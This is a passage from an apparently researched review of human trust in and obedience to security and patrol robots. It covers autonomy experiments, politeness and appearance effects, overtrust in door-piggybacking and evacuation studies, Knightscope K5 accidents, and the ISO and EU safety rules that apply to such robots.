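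The groups were too small to detect a medium effect reliably. With 16 people in one and 17 in the other, the standard error of the difference between their averages is √(1/16 + 1/17), or about 0.35 standard deviations. For an 80 per cent chance of a significant result at the 5 per cent threshold, the true difference has to be nearly three times the standard error, or about one standard deviation. If the true difference were half a standard deviation, which is a medium effect, an experiment of this size would detect it little more than a quarter of the time. Detecting it 80 per cent of the time would take about 64 people in each group.

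A difference in behaviour is even harder to detect. Twelve of the 17 people in the remote-control group showed the robot an identity document. If all 16 people in the other group had done so, the difference would have been only just significant (p = 0.044), and a single refusal would have made it non-significant.

The sincerity result also looks weaker because the researchers compared the groups on twelve measures, made up of four trust scales, three scales of social impressions and five behaviours. If the twelve tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5 per cent threshold would be 46 per cent. The real figure is probably lower because related scales tend to rise and fall together. Multiplying the p-value by the number of tests, a simple correction, raises it from 0.038 to about 0.45.

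Random assignment did not produce well-matched groups. Before meeting the robot, the remote-control group scored 85 for conscientiousness and the autonomous group scored 70. Fallahi and colleagues acknowledge that this may have affected behaviour, since conscientious people tend to follow rules. If so, the difference between the groups could have hidden a greater willingness to obey the autonomous robot. Participants may also have done what Pepper asked because they thought that was their role in an experiment, which would make both groups behave alike whatever they thought of the robot.

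### Autonomy with a hand on the leash

Some studies suggest that people are most comfortable with a robot that does a lot by itself but that somebody can restrain. Chonkar, Hemkumar and colleagues had 26 people on a university campus in Texas walk down a hallway towards a Spot robot five times (*Look to my Lead*). Spot drove itself every time and moved aside to let them pass. It was either alone or with a researcher who walked beside it, held it on a leash, held a guide-dog harness, or walked behind it and pretended to steer with a game controller.

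When participants compared all five versions at the end, they ranked the remote-controlled, leashed and harnessed robots as the safest, and were most comfortable getting close to the leashed and harnessed ones. Yet they had rated the leashed robot almost as autonomous as the one walking alone, and 1.6 points above the remote-controlled one on a five-point scale. They did not rank the robot among the safest when a researcher only walked beside it, so the person's ability to hold it back seems to matter.

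These results call for caution because participants' safety ratings after each encounter did not differ significantly. Differences appeared only in the final ranking, which encourages people to look for contrasts. Most people are also used to seeing dogs on leashes, so the results may not apply to a wheeled patrol robot, on which a leash might just look silly.

A study by Heerink and colleagues, which Hancock and colleagues included in their analysis, similarly found that older adults trusted an assistive robot somewhat more when they could adjust how much it did by itself (d = 0.35). Fallahi and colleagues also cite an experiment by Chen and colleagues in which medium autonomy was best for building trust while a robot cleared a table. But by Fallahi and colleagues' description, the experiment also compared a robot that took people's trust into account when choosing its moves with one that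 did not, so the benefit may have come from that difference rather than from medium autonomy.

### Why autonomy might raise or lower trust

People may trust an autonomous robot less because they feel they have lost control of it. The leash rankings and the adjustable assistant fit this explanation, but in the four experiments in the previous section, people's sense of control was unrelated to their trust. Perhaps control makes people feel safer around a robot without making them think better of it.

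Unpredictability is a different complaint from lack of control. A train passenger has no control over the train but knows where it will go. Hancock and colleagues describe a bomb-disposal crew that called its robot "Sgt. Talon" and gave it promotions and Purple Hearts. They also describe an armed robot called SWORD, which soldiers in Iraq never used in the field because malfunctions had made it move unexpectedly. Operators drove both robots by remote control, so autonomy can't explain why soldiers trusted only one of them.

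A third possibility is that autonomous robots threaten people's sense of being special. This fits some of the results from Złotowski and colleagues, but their participants' worries about jobs and safety often explained more. A robot could make people afraid of being hurt or replaced without making them feel less special.

People may infer that a robot is good at its job because someone has let it work alone. This would raise trust, at least until the robot made mistakes.

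These explanations are easy to confuse because they use "autonomy" in different senses. Kim and colleagues point out in their *Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human-Robot Interaction* that if autonomy means less human input, people could be reluctant to deal with a robot because they lose control, but if it means a sophisticated mind, they could be reluctant because they find the robot's intelligence threatening. Varying one of these at a time would help to separate the explanations.

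| Explanation | Should raise trust | Should matter much less |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | A stop button within reach | A signal before each move |
| Unpredictability | A signal before each move | Greater skill at the task |
| Threat to human status | Clear limits on what the robot can do | A signal before each move |
| Inference from autonomy to competence | A record of good performance | A stop button |

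In a useful experiment, everyone would see the same robot make the same moves and mistakes. Participants would have a working stop button, a light showing which way the robot was about to turn, both, or neither. If the button raised trust even among people who never pressed it, that would support loss of control as the reason for lower trust. If the light alone raised trust just as much, unpredictability would be the better explanation. To test whether people infer competence from autonomy, the researchers could also tell some participants the robot's true error rate. If people trusted a robot described as autonomous more only when they didn't know its error rate, they were probably treating autonomy as a sign of skill.

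### Why a guard may differ from a helper

In the army version of their meta-analysis, Hancock and colleagues use Lee and See's 2004 definition of trust, "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. That definition suits a robot arm, which serves its operator's goals, but a security robot serves the goals of the site's owner. A woman crossing a car park at night may also want attackers kept out, but she wants to get home without being filmed or mistaken for a trespasser.

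Competence therefore means something different to her. If she thinks the robot is good at spotting people, she may be more confident that it would notice an attack, but also more worried that it will notice her taking a shortcut through a private loading bay. She could rate its ability higher while her willingness to be vulnerable to it stays the same or falls.

A passer-by has less evidence for judging a robot than an operator, who sees it succeed or fail at each target and can adjust his trust. She sees the robot for perhaps half a minute and rarely learns whether its last ten alerts were right, so she has to judge it by its appearance and what she has heard about its purpose. This may be one reason stated intent mattered in the experiment by Lyons, Jessup and Vo.

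A guard who watches a security robot's video feed is in much the same position as the operators in the shared-control experiments, because the robot makes his job easier. Greater autonomy could raise his trust and lower a visitor's at the same site. If so, a manager who surveyed only the staff would overestimate how much people there trust the robot.

The visitor is also vulnerable in a way that few experiments reproduce. *A meta analysis of vulnerability and trust* notes that researchers often define trust in terms of vulnerability and then overlook its role. Hancock and colleagues had already criticized the studies in their own analysis for asking people whether they would trust a robot in a risky situation without putting them in one. Participants in a helper experiment can usually put down the controls and leave, but a visitor whom a security robot has wrongly reported can't undo the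 report by walking away, and leaving in a hurry may make her look more suspicious.

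## What else changes whether people trust and obey a security robot?

Reliability, politeness, appearance and location all affect what people think of a security robot, and some of these effects seem larger than the effects researchers have found for autonomy. People's behavior is harder to predict than their opinions. Students have held a door open for a robot they thought might be a bomb, and volunteers have followed a robot through smoke after watching it go to the wrong room.

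### The man at the checkpoint

Researchers at the US Air Force Research Laboratory and several partner institutions based three experiments on the checkpoint film. It shows a real robot that speaks in a man's voice, displays its decisions on a screen and waves approved visitors through with its arms. The robot admits two men, then turns a third away and sends him to the main security facility. He looks confused, comes closer and tries to scan his badge again. The robot gives a final warning, signals that force is authorised and shines a strobe light at him. He covers his eyes and retreats.

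Gallimore and colleagues designed the scene to leave viewers unsure whether the robot or the man was at fault. That makes it a good test of attitudes, because viewers have to decide for themselves. The scene isn't quite neutral, though, because all the viewers had already read that the robot's job was to keep unauthorised people out and that it might use its light after a warning. This probably made the dazzling look more like procedure than malfunction.

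The 200 viewers in Gallimore and colleagues' study found the robot competent but uncaring. On seven-point scales where 4 was neutral, they gave it about 4.5 for ability, 4.1 for integrity and 2.8 for benevolence. Because benevolence was its weakest score, reading badges more accurately would do little to make people trust it more.

*Trusting Autonomous Security Robots* used the scene to vary both the robot's reliability and its stated intent. Two levels of reliability and four statements of intent made eight versions, and each of the 320 participants saw one. Reliability affected both trust and perceived trustworthiness, but the researchers attribute only a change in perceived trustworthiness to the statements of intent. Someone can believe that a robot means well and still be unwilling to risk an encounter with it. In the later experiment on decision authority, however, a benevolent description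 raised trust.

The experiment was also better at detecting an effect of reliability than one of intent. If the groups were equal in size, the reliability comparison had 160 people in each group, and a difference of about 0.22 standard deviations would have been significant. Each statement of intent had only 80 people, so the difference between any two had to reach about 0.31 standard deviations to be significant. The experiment could easily have missed a small effect of intent on trust.

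Viewers' personalities and beliefs about machines also matter. Lyons, Nam and colleagues (2020), in *The Role of Individual Differences as Predictors of Trust*, measured both in 316 people who were shown the robot using force. Three measures each predicted trust in the robot after controlling for the others: agreeableness, the belief that automated systems are nearly perfect (high expectations), and the belief that a system is broken if it makes a single error (all-or-none beliefs). Agreeableness, high expectations and intellect, a trait close to curiosity about ideas, predicted how much people wanted such robots in use.

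With 316 people, a correlation of only 0.11 is statistically significant, but it would account for only about 1 per cent of the differences in trust. So these traits could influence trust and still be of very little use to a site manager trying to predict how much a particular visitor will trust the robot.

Gallimore and colleagues cite earlier work in which people with all-or-none beliefs, who think one mistake makes a machine untrustworthy, tended to trust automation more. This is surprising, since such people might be expected to trust it less. Perhaps they trust a machine fully until they see it fail, and in an ambiguous film they can blame the man with the badge instead of the robot. If so, they might lose that trust after one well-publicised error.

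### Women, men and army bases

In Gallimore and colleagues' experiment, women trusted the robot more than men did, with average scores of 3.89 and 3.39. The effect was small (r = 0.16). A randomly chosen woman from the sample would have a higher trust score than a randomly chosen man about 60 per cent of the time, counting ties as half. Women also gave higher ratings for ability (4.73 against 4.30, r = 0.14) and benevolence (3.11 against 2.62, r = 0.15), but not reliably for integrity.

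Gallimore and colleagues suggest that women, who report more fear of crime, may see a robot as an impartial guard that is less likely to exploit them. A simpler explanation is that all three visitors in the film are men, including the one who gets dazzled, so male viewers may have found it easier to imagine themselves in his place. The researchers acknowledge this, and a version with a woman at the gate would test it. Women are not simply more trusting in general. In experiments where people hand money to a stranger who may return some of it, men sometimes hand over more and sometimes there is no difference.

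The setting mattered much more than the viewer's sex. The table shows how much viewers wanted such a robot in each setting, rated from 1 to 5.

| Setting | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Military installation | 3.46 |
| Forward operating base | 3.24 |
| Government building | 3.06 |
| Police station | 2.89 |
| Crowd control at a military event | 2.75 |
| High-crime neighbourhood | 2.74 |
| College campus | 2.57 |
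| Hospital | 2.40 |
| Crowd control at a public event | 2.36 |
| Low-crime neighbourhood | 2.19 |
| Home | 2.00 |

Only three settings are rated above the midpoint of 3, and none is a place where most people shop, study or live. The test comparing military with public use gave t(199) = 12.66. Dividing by the square root of 200 gives a large effect of 0.90 standard deviations of the differences between each person's two ratings. Both later experiments that compared the two kinds of setting found the same preference.

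The robot and its powers were identical in every row of the table, so autonomy cannot explain the differences. But the introduction to the film mentioned that soldiers use similar lights at their gates, and the scene looks more like a base than a shopping centre. Viewers may have thought the robot suited a base partly because they had just seen it in a similar setting. The ratings for neighbourhoods are harder to explain that way. People wanted the robot more where crime is high, perhaps because they thought it was needed more there, or perhaps only because they preferred to have it away from their own street.

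### Manners, looks and power

Polite wording can make a guard seem fairer and less intimidating. In one experiment, 118 Americans rated the politeness of six ways to ask for a bag. "Hello. Would you mind letting me inspect your bag?" scored 4.62 out of 5, while "Stop", followed by a flat demand for the bag, scored 1.17. The researchers then gave these lines to a guard at the entrance to an office building, shown to some viewers as a muscular metal humanoid and to others as a man. In an animated version with 213 viewers, the polite guard scored 4.17 for fairness and 2.20 for intimidation, while the rude one scored 2.31 and 4.14.

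Much of the drop in perceived fairness came from the guard's opening word. In an earlier version of the study that used still pictures, viewers rated a guard who said "Stop" and then asked nicely as less fair (2.74) than one who said "Hello" and then demanded the bag (3.05). They rated the robot and the human similarly, and it made little difference whether the guard was rude to an old woman or a young man.

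That last result is a little worrying, because viewers who were asked about fairness answered largely according to how polite the robot was. A robot that stopped only teenagers might still score well on a questionnaire like this one if it always greeted them first.

Politeness also improved people's impressions of robots in the eight experiments of *Politeness in Human–Robot Interaction*. The experiments used a robotic arm and a mobile robot, and they included younger and older adults, videos and live encounters. The task was setting a table, so participants had no reason to fear the robot. The live results make it less likely that the effect is limited to videos, but they don't show how people react when a robot stops them at a door.

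The effect of appearance is less clear. In the virtual reality study described earlier, Ye and Robert found that people rated the humanoid Pepper above the Knightscope robot, while a third robot, RAMSEE, did not differ significantly from either. Only about 20 of the 60 participants rated each robot, so only differences of roughly 0.6 standard deviations or more could be significant, and RAMSEE may lie between the other two. Pepper has a face and arms, unlike the Knightscope robot, but the two also differ in size and outline, and the experiment can't show which of these differences people liked.

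*Security Robot Power and Acceptance* (Ye and Robert, 2025) examines what gives a robot influence over people. It uses the five sources of power distinguished by the psychologists French and Raven. A guard can have power over people by rewarding them, punishing them, holding a recognised position, knowing more than they do, or being someone they like and identify with. A security robot may combine several of these. Hangzhou's traffic robots, for example, wear police caps that signal position, and their link to the police carries a threat of punishment.

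*Rewarding Trust* focuses on rewards because public resistance can make security robots less effective. A mall's robot might, for instance, give parking vouchers to shoppers who keep a fire lane clear. Many shoppers would presumably cooperate, but that would be weak evidence that they would rely on the robot if somebody followed them to their car. A useful experiment would therefore measure trust and cooperation separately, and keep measuring both after the vouchers ran out.

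### Are these effects bigger than that of autonomy?

The table roughly compares the published results, giving each gap in standard deviations. The figures for reliability and appearance are the smallest gaps that could have been statistically significant in a simple comparison of equal groups, so the real gaps were probably larger.

| Comparison | What people rated | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable or unreliable checkpoint robot | Trust | At least 0.2 |
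| Women or men watching the checkpoint film | Trust | 0.34 |
| Pepper or Knightscope robot | Ability, integrity, desire to use | At least 0.6 |
| Military or public use | Desire to use | 0.90 |
| Polite or rude guard, still pictures | Fairness | About 0.8 |
| Polite or rude guard, animation | Fairness | About 2 |
| Pepper described as autonomous or as remote-controlled | Sincerity | About 0.75, in favour of autonomy |

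The autonomy figure is an estimate from the p-value for sincerity, the only trust scale that showed a significant difference in the Pepper experiment. The experiments' designs exaggerate how much more manners seem to matter than autonomy. Each viewer in the politeness experiments saw both polite and rude guards within a few minutes, so the difference was easy to notice, whereas each person who met Pepper heard only one account of who controlled it. The politeness experiments also measured fairness and friendliness, and a person can find a guard friendly without being willing to depend on it.

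A fair comparison needs one experiment that varies several factors and records a single outcome. An experiment outside two student residences at Harvard came close to this.

### Letting a robot through the door

In *Piggybacking Robots*, Booth, Tompkin and colleagues (2017) placed a small wheeled robot at the locked doors of student residences, where it asked passers-by, "Would you let me in?" Only people with the right card could open the doors, and the robot had no card. Signs told people not to admit strangers, and less than a week earlier every student had received an email about thieves who followed people inside. The robot had a camera, and a hidden operator drove it and chose its lines. The researchers ran 72 trials with 108 people, none of whom knew about the experiment in advance.

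Three of the 16 people who came alone (19 per cent) helped the plain robot in. The researchers then put a box of cookies on the robot, branded with the name of an invented company, Robot Grub, and had it add that it was making a delivery. This time 16 of 21 people (76 per cent) let it in. The samples are small, but the 95 per cent intervals do not overlap. They run from 4 to 46 per cent for the plain robot and from 53 to 92 per cent for the delivery robot.

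People in groups were more willing to help than people alone. Ten of 14 groups admitted the plain robot. In one group, someone asked it, "Do you have swipe?", meaning an access card. The robot repeated its request, and the group let it in anyway.

People who noticed a danger were not much more careful. In 15 trials somebody mentioned, either to the robot or in the interview afterwards, that it might be a bomb, and in 13 of those trials they let it in. Booth and colleagues suggest that students may have assumed the guards or somebody else would deal with the problem. Novelty probably also made people more willing to let the robot in, as one student did so just to share a video of it.

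Booth and colleagues also asked whether people thought the robot was acting autonomously. Disguising the robot as a courier multiplied the odds that people would help it by 6.7, and being in a group multiplied them by 3.3. The odds ratio for beliefs about autonomy was 1.5, where 1 means no effect, and was not significant. On this evidence, a robot's apparent purpose matters far more than beliefs about its autonomy.

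Autonomy could still matter. Working back from the reported test, the data fit anything from half the odds to nearly five times the odds. The researchers also never told participants who was in control, so people who thought the robot was autonomous may have differed in other ways from those who thought somebody was driving it. People were more likely to speak to the robot if they thought a person was operating it (61 per cent) than if they thought it was autonomous (33 per cent). People may talk to a robot because they think somebody is listening, without being any more willing to open the door.

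Participants' trust in autonomous systems, which they rated from 1 to 5, predicted only moderately whether they helped the robot. The correlation was 0.38, which accounts for about 15 per cent of the variation. Participants gave the rating after the encounter, when those who had just opened the door had a reason to sound trusting. Disguising the robot as a courier quadrupled the rate of help but made little difference to trust. Among people who came alone, average trust was 3.10 for those who met the plain robot and 3.06 for those who met the courier.

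Booth and colleagues describe every case in which someone let the robot in as overtrust, which they define as a belief that the robot will not deceive anyone or put them at risk. The definition fits a student who thought the robot was delivering cookies, but it hardly fits someone who thinks it might carry a bomb and still opens the door, since that person recognizes the risk but doesn't act on it. Counting both as overtrust obscures the different remedies they need. Better information might correct the first student's mistake, but the second needs somebody to call, or a door that stays secure even when people are too polite to refuse entry.

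People let other people through secure doors too. Booth and colleagues cite a US government test from about 1999 in which undercover agents followed airport staff into restricted areas in 71 of 75 attempts. People may let robots in out of the same habit, but a building that relies on staff to challenge strangers would need to tell them that a delivery logo doesn't prove that a robot is allowed in.

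### Following a robot through smoke

*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* tested volunteers in a simulated emergency, described in Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016). A robot led each volunteer to a conference room. For some, it first went into the wrong room and circled twice. For several others, it stopped, and an experimenter said it had broken down. Once the volunteers were inside the conference room with the door closed, artificial smoke filled the hallway and set off an alarm. When they came out, the robot, lit up in red, was pointing with white arms towards an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked door they had come in through.

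All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, including those who had seen it wander. With so small a sample, the true share of people who would refuse could still be as high as about one in nine, but the researchers had expected the robot's mistakes to put many people off. *The Development of Overtrust* notes that people did not follow a faulty robot in the same team's earlier virtual tests, which involved no physical danger. It suggests that danger may make people rely on a robot, perhaps because doing so lets them hand over responsibility.

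Those virtual tests are another sign that people who watch the checkpoint film at home may understate how much they would rely on a security robot in an emergency. Most patrol work isn't an emergency, though, and the film may be a better guide to how people respond to robots on routine patrols.

The volunteers had some reason to follow the robot. It had "Emergency Guide Robot" written on its side, and several of them said afterwards that the sign made it seem legitimate. Visitors who don't know a building may reasonably assume that its owner has given the emergency robot better information than they have, so following it to an unfamiliar back exit is not foolish in itself. It becomes overtrust when a person ignores good evidence against the robot. In a further test, the robot made obvious errors during the emergency itself, and some volunteers still obeyed when it directed them to a dark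 room blocked by furniture. Georgia Tech recruited 42 volunteers for the whole project, so few people can have faced that choice.

People don't always follow robots in an evacuation. *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (Wagner, 2021) describes another team's simulated evacuation in which only about 12 per cent of people followed the robot. The Georgia Tech volunteers had met their robot minutes before and had already followed it once, which may partly explain why more of them followed it. In a later virtual experiment that Wagner reports, more people followed the guidance of robots that led them all the way to an exit than of robots that stood at corners and pointed. Most security robots could only point, since they are slow and can't use stairs. Wagner (2024) still concluded in a talk, *Understanding Human-Robot Trust During Emergencies*, that people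 tend to rely on robots when they should not.

### When a robot says the exit is closed

Only one of these field experiments used a robot acting as a guard. On two Sunday afternoons, a PR2, a large research robot with two arms, stood in front of a main exit of a public building and told people to use another exit 30 metres away. It couldn't move from its place, and people had room to walk around it. In the first version, it spoke and held a sign saying the exit was closed, and 29 of 37 people obeyed (78 per cent). In the second, it had no sign, but it raised its body and spread its arms if someone kept approaching. People rated this version more aggressive (2.35 out of 5, against 1.73), and 29 of 48 obeyed it (60 per cent).

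The result counts against the idea that a security robot has to be intimidating to be effective, and it fits the politeness experiments. It doesn't establish that threatening behaviour backfires, because the difference between 78 and 60 per cent is not quite significant (p is about 0.08) and the gentler robot also had the sign, which may have made the closure more believable.

The experimenters thought that people obeyed because they trusted the robot and felt safe near it. In the second version, those who obeyed scored 2.92 on the question about safety and those who refused scored 2.33. But the question was how safe people felt, while 5 on the scale meant "extremely unsafe". If people followed the scale as written, those who obeyed felt less safe than those who refused. The difference was also not statistically significant by the usual standard, so we can't tell from the experiment whether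 people obeyed out of trust or unease.

They may have needed neither. Suppose that going to the other exit costs half a minute, and that ignoring a correct instruction costs two minutes because the door turns out to be locked. If p is the probability that the robot is right, obeying makes sense when

p × 120 seconds > (1 − p) × 30 seconds,

which means whenever p is above 0.2. Someone who thinks the robot is probably wrong, by odds of three to one, should still take the other exit. When obeying is cheap, a high rate of obedience says very little about trust. A robot that told people to hand over their phones would be a better test, because they would have something to lose.

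People can also trust a robot and still not obey it. A resident may be confident that the robot in his lobby is accurate but walk past its warning because he is late. In an online experiment about handing control to a simulated drone, people's overall trust was closely related to how capable and well-intentioned they thought the drone was, but whether they would hand over a given task also depended on the task.

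So a landlord who wants to know whether people will leave when the robot tells them to should count how many leave, but he has to ask tenants whether they feel safer. He could keep a robot that people obey but resent, or one that they like but ignore, if he uses either figure in place of the other.

### Trust that fits the machine

Makers and clients want people to trust their robots, but McKenna and colleagues note that too much trust can put people in danger, and too little can lead them to reject a robot that would have helped. The usual aim is calibrated trust, which means relying on a robot only as far as its real performance justifies. *Trust in the Danger Zone* (Lin, Panganiban and colleagues, 2022) describes the benefit as being able to use what a machine does well without being misled by its errors.

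The right amount of trust depends on where the robot is working as well as on how good it is. Take an invented robot that raises an alarm for 90 per cent of real threats and for 10 per cent of harmless scenes. On a street where 1 scene in 100 contains a threat, the chance that an alarm is genuine is

(0.90 × 0.01) / (0.90 × 0.01 + 0.10 × 0.99) ≈ 0.08.

Outside a building where 1 scene in 4 contains a threat, the same calculation gives 0.75. With the same robot and software, a guard who believed every alarm would be right three times in four at the building and about one time in twelve on the street.

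People seem to make some allowance for this. Lin and colleagues paired 118 participants with a robot that judged whether each of 24 simulated city scenes contained a threat. Some scenes had signs of danger, such as broken windows. Participants trusted the robot's verdict more when it agreed with those signs, which is roughly what the calculation implies they should do.

A robot is most valuable when it notices something the guard has missed, such as a weapon in a quiet, well-kept street, but that is also when the guard is most inclined to doubt it. A guard who trusts a robot only when it confirms his own impression gains little from it. He may also become overconfident if the robot shares his mistakes, because its agreement feels like a second opinion.

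Lin and colleagues also varied the robot's method. Half the participants read that it relied on physical evidence, such as weapons detected by sensors, and half that it relied on psychological cues, such as facial expressions. People's scores on several attitude questionnaires predicted their trust better in the psychological version. Preconceptions may matter more when a robot relies on psychological cues, because the evidence is weaker and passers-by can't easily check the robot's conclusions.

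People should also trust some of a robot's functions more than others. A patrol robot may be excellent at steering around a pushchair but poor at judging what people intend. Someone who watches it move smoothly through a crowd sees only the first skill, and could easily assume it also has the second.

### Getting the message to passers-by

Staff can match their trust to a robot's performance most easily, because they can learn how often its alarms are false. People on the street need some other signal, and recent field studies suggest that many would miss it. None of the studies from 2025 and 2026 seems to concern a security robot, but the closest ones show how people behave around robots they didn't choose to meet.

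*Peek into the `White-Box'* (2025) examined how bystanders respond when a robot on the street is uncertain. Much of the time, most people walked past without noticing the robot, particularly at two sites full of commuters. An animated flagpole on top drew little more attention. Those who noticed the robot usually turned their heads and kept walking. A few came closer, took photographs or discussed it with friends, then left.

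People cooperate with delivery robots in a more practical way. In *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By* (2026), researchers walked alongside the robots through crowded streets and saw pedestrians repeatedly give way. But few people looked down, so the knee-high robots often came close to hitting someone. Pedestrians seemed to care more about keeping their distance from one another than from the robots. Outside restaurants, some casually opened the lids of parked robots while waiting for their own food.

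An observer can't tell whether a pedestrian who steps aside for a delivery robot trusts it, is being polite or just doesn't want to trip. Security robots are usually bigger and more noticeable, but counting how many people stop when one speaks would leave the same uncertainty about why they stopped.

Some researchers use simulation to study riskier questions. *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* (2025), for example, puts people in a simulated attack to examine what difference a robot can make.

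Hangzhou's traffic robots could supply some of the missing field evidence, since they deal with thousands of riders at fixed junctions. The published totals count warnings given, so they don't show whether riders obeyed. Researchers could learn more by announcing the robots' link to the police at only some junctions and comparing how many riders move back after the first warning. Asking a sample of the riders who moved back whether the robot had judged them correctly would show how many obeyed even though they thought it was wrong.

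## How safe and how useful have patrol robots been?

Patrol robots have rarely been reported to injure people, but there is little good evidence that they reduce crime. The best-known collision left a toddler with a scrape and a bruise. In a more troubling failure, a woman pressed a robot's emergency button during a fight, and the call did not go to the police. Most of the American deployments that reporters have traced since 2015 have ended, although some of those robots worked well enough.

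### A collision with a toddler

On 7 July 2016, a K5 and a 16-month-old boy collided at the Stanford Shopping Center in Palo Alto, California. In an incident report six days later, Knightscope (2016) wrote that the boy had left his guardians and run towards the robot. By the company's account, the robot veered left to avoid him, but he ran backwards into its front quarter. It then stopped and he fell. The company reported a scrape on his leg and a bruise with minor swelling, and apologised for what it called a "freakish accident".

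The boy's mother, Tiffany Teng, said the robot hit his head, he fell face down and the robot "did not stop", according to Robitzski's *'Suicidal Robot' Investigation Finds There was 'No Foul Play'*. Later news reports said it also ran over his foot. The Stanford Daily's *Knightscope issues report on robot incident at Stanford Mall* reported that the mall suspended its robots pending an investigation.

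Knightscope's own account also varied slightly. In KTVU's *Shopping center docks security robots after child injured in accident*, the company said its video did not show the robot knocking the boy down. In KTVU's summary of the video, the robot veered away and stopped before the boy ran into it, but in the incident report it stopped only on contact. The difference matters because a robot still moving when it touches a child can run over him.

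Knightscope also pointed out that the robot's sensors registered no vibration and that its motors did not fault, as they would if the robot hit an obstacle. This evidence is weaker than it sounds. *300 Pound Security Robot Reportedly Runs Over Toddler at California Mall* (Farber, 2016) gives the robot's weight as about 300 lb (136 kg), and a child of that age weighs perhaps 11 kg. Pushing him along would have slowed the robot by less than 8 per cent, so the effect on the motors might have been very small.

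The company's strongest point was that its K5s had driven more than 25,000 miles with no other reported incident. But one injury in 25,000 miles is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about one per million miles to one per 4,500 miles. Miles are also a poor measure of exposure, since a robot circling an empty car park at night can cover many miles without coming near a person.

### How much room a robot needs to stop

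Later K5s are heavier. For one weighing about 180 kg and moving at its top speed of 1.3 m/s, the energy of motion is

½ × 180 × 1.3² ≈ 150 joules.

Suppose the robot takes 0.3 seconds to react to an obstacle and then brakes at 1 m/s². These are assumptions for the sake of the example, not Knightscope's specifications. The distance it needs to stop is

(1.3 × 0.3) + 1.3² / (2 × 1) = 0.39 + 0.85 ≈ 1.2 metres.

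The robot cannot stop in time if a child steps backwards into its path half a metre ahead, however good its sensors are. It travels 0.39 metres before it starts braking and hits the child at about 1.2 m/s, which is nearly full speed. If the child keeps backing towards it at 0.5 m/s, the robot has to start reacting when the child is about 2 metres away, because the child covers 0.8 metres while it is stopping.

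A site manager can make the robot much safer around children by slowing it down during opening hours, though it will complete fewer rounds. Knightscope gave about 1 mph (0.45 m/s) as the typical speed in 2016. At that speed, the robot has about 18 joules of kinetic energy and stops within 25 centimetres.

In a simple bump, a child would absorb much less than 150 joules. If the robot knocks an 11 kg toddler backwards and he is free to move, it loses only about 17 joules. The remaining energy becomes dangerous if he is against a wall or on the ground in front of the robot, and the motors add to it while they keep pushing. Whether a robot stops immediately after touching a child therefore matters more than whether it touches the child at all, and Teng and Knightscope disagreed about whether the robot stopped.

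### A fall and an unanswered button

In July 2017, a K5 nicknamed Steve fell into a fountain at Washington Harbour, a complex in Washington, DC. Knightscope told Robitzski that the robot's wheel-slip software had missed a skid on loose bricks, so its drop-detection system did not work there. The Independent reported that the company sent a replacement within 48 hours and gave the client a month's credit. Many people online found the accident funny, but the robot could have injured someone sitting on the steps below.

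Both accidents were navigation failures, in which the robot moved where it shouldn't have or didn't stop when it should have. In Huntington Park, a small city near Los Angeles, the robot moved as intended, but something else failed.

NBC News' *A RoboCop, a park and a fight* (2019) describes a fight in the car park of Salt Lake Park. A visitor, Cogo Guebara, ran to the patrolling K5, which had "POLICE" written on its body, and pressed its emergency button. The robot said "step out of the way". She kept pressing, then crouched in front of the camera in case the robot needed to see her face. A man with her dialled 911 instead. About 15 minutes later, after the fight had ended, an ambulance took away a woman with a bleeding head. The robot had continued along its route, occasionally asking visitors to keep the park clean.

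Huntington Park's police chief, Cosme Lozano, said the button was not yet connected to his department and that calls went to Knightscope. The police couldn't see the live video either. Nothing in the report suggests that the delay made the woman's injury worse, since somebody else had a phone, but a person alone without one would have been at greater risk.

Better navigation would not have helped Guebara. For a button to bring help, the robot has to register the press, the connection has to work, somebody has to answer, that person has to alert the police, and an officer has to come. If each step independently works 95 per cent of the time, help arrives about 77 per cent of the time. If the call goes to the wrong place, help is unlikely to come even when everything else works. A client can easily test the whole process by pressing the button at odd hours and timing the response.

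Lozano said the city had put up no signs about the robot because it did not want to advertise features that didn't work yet. But anyone could press the button, and another visitor asked NBC News whether she should still call 911. A snack bar worker said people felt secure enough around the robot to leave their children. That looks like overtrust, and the city could have reduced it with a sign.

Knightscope's executive vice president, Stacy Stephens, confirmed to NBC News that the public's uncertainty about what the robot can do is part of how it deters crime. Overestimating the robot may send a thief elsewhere, but it may also lead a victim to waste minutes seeking help from it. A notice reading "This button does not call the police" would have protected the victim without revealing anything about the cameras to the thief.

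### What the safety rules cover

The International Organization for Standardization's *Robots and robotic devices* (ISO 13482, 2014) is the main international standard for robots that work close to people. It sets safety requirements for three kinds of "personal care" robot: mobile servants, machines that physically assist people, and machines that carry them. The requirements cover stopping, speed, contact with people, navigation errors and wrong decisions by the robot. The standard excludes robots faster than 20 km/h and those for "military or public force" applications. A mall's patrol robot might therefore count as a mobile servant, but the same robot used by police may fall outside the standard.

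According to the standard, no exhaustive, internationally recognised limits for pain or injury in collisions existed when ISO published it. An engineer could therefore calculate that a robot carries 150 joules but have no agreed limit to compare that with. None of the standard's hazard headings covers unanswered calls for help.

Salvini, Paez Granados and Billard (2021), in *On the Safety of Mobile Robots Serving in Public Spaces*, argued that the standard does not adequately protect pedestrians and bystanders. In their view, it implicitly assumes that public places have the same hazards as homes and offices, and it neglects crowds, social norms about personal distance, and people's misbehaviour.

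Crowding, startled bystanders and deliberate misbehaviour all affect patrol robots. In a crowd, a robot seldom has 1.2 metres of clear floor in front of it. It can also startle someone by passing close without touching them, and that person may step into somebody else's path. In Huntington Park, a cyclist doing a wheelie deliberately rode into the robot, and vandals tipped it over soon after it arrived. A designer who plans only for cooperative users won't have considered where a 180 kg robot will fall if someone pushes it over.

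ISO is revising the standard. The new edition, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, covers robots in commercial as well as personal use, which suits patrol robots better. Its final draft was still in the approval phase in June 2026. An earlier draft, ISO's *Robotics* (2024), contained no requirements for robots that take part in road traffic, so robots that patrol streets would still need separate rules.

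The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) applies from 20 January 2027, according to EU-OSHA, the EU's agency for safety at work. Robots that reach the market before then must comply with the older directive of 2006, as the law firm Baker McKenzie explains. The new regulation defines machinery broadly enough to include any powered patrol robot, and makers must meet its health and safety requirements before they sell a machine. The regulation does not specify who pays if a machine injures somebody.

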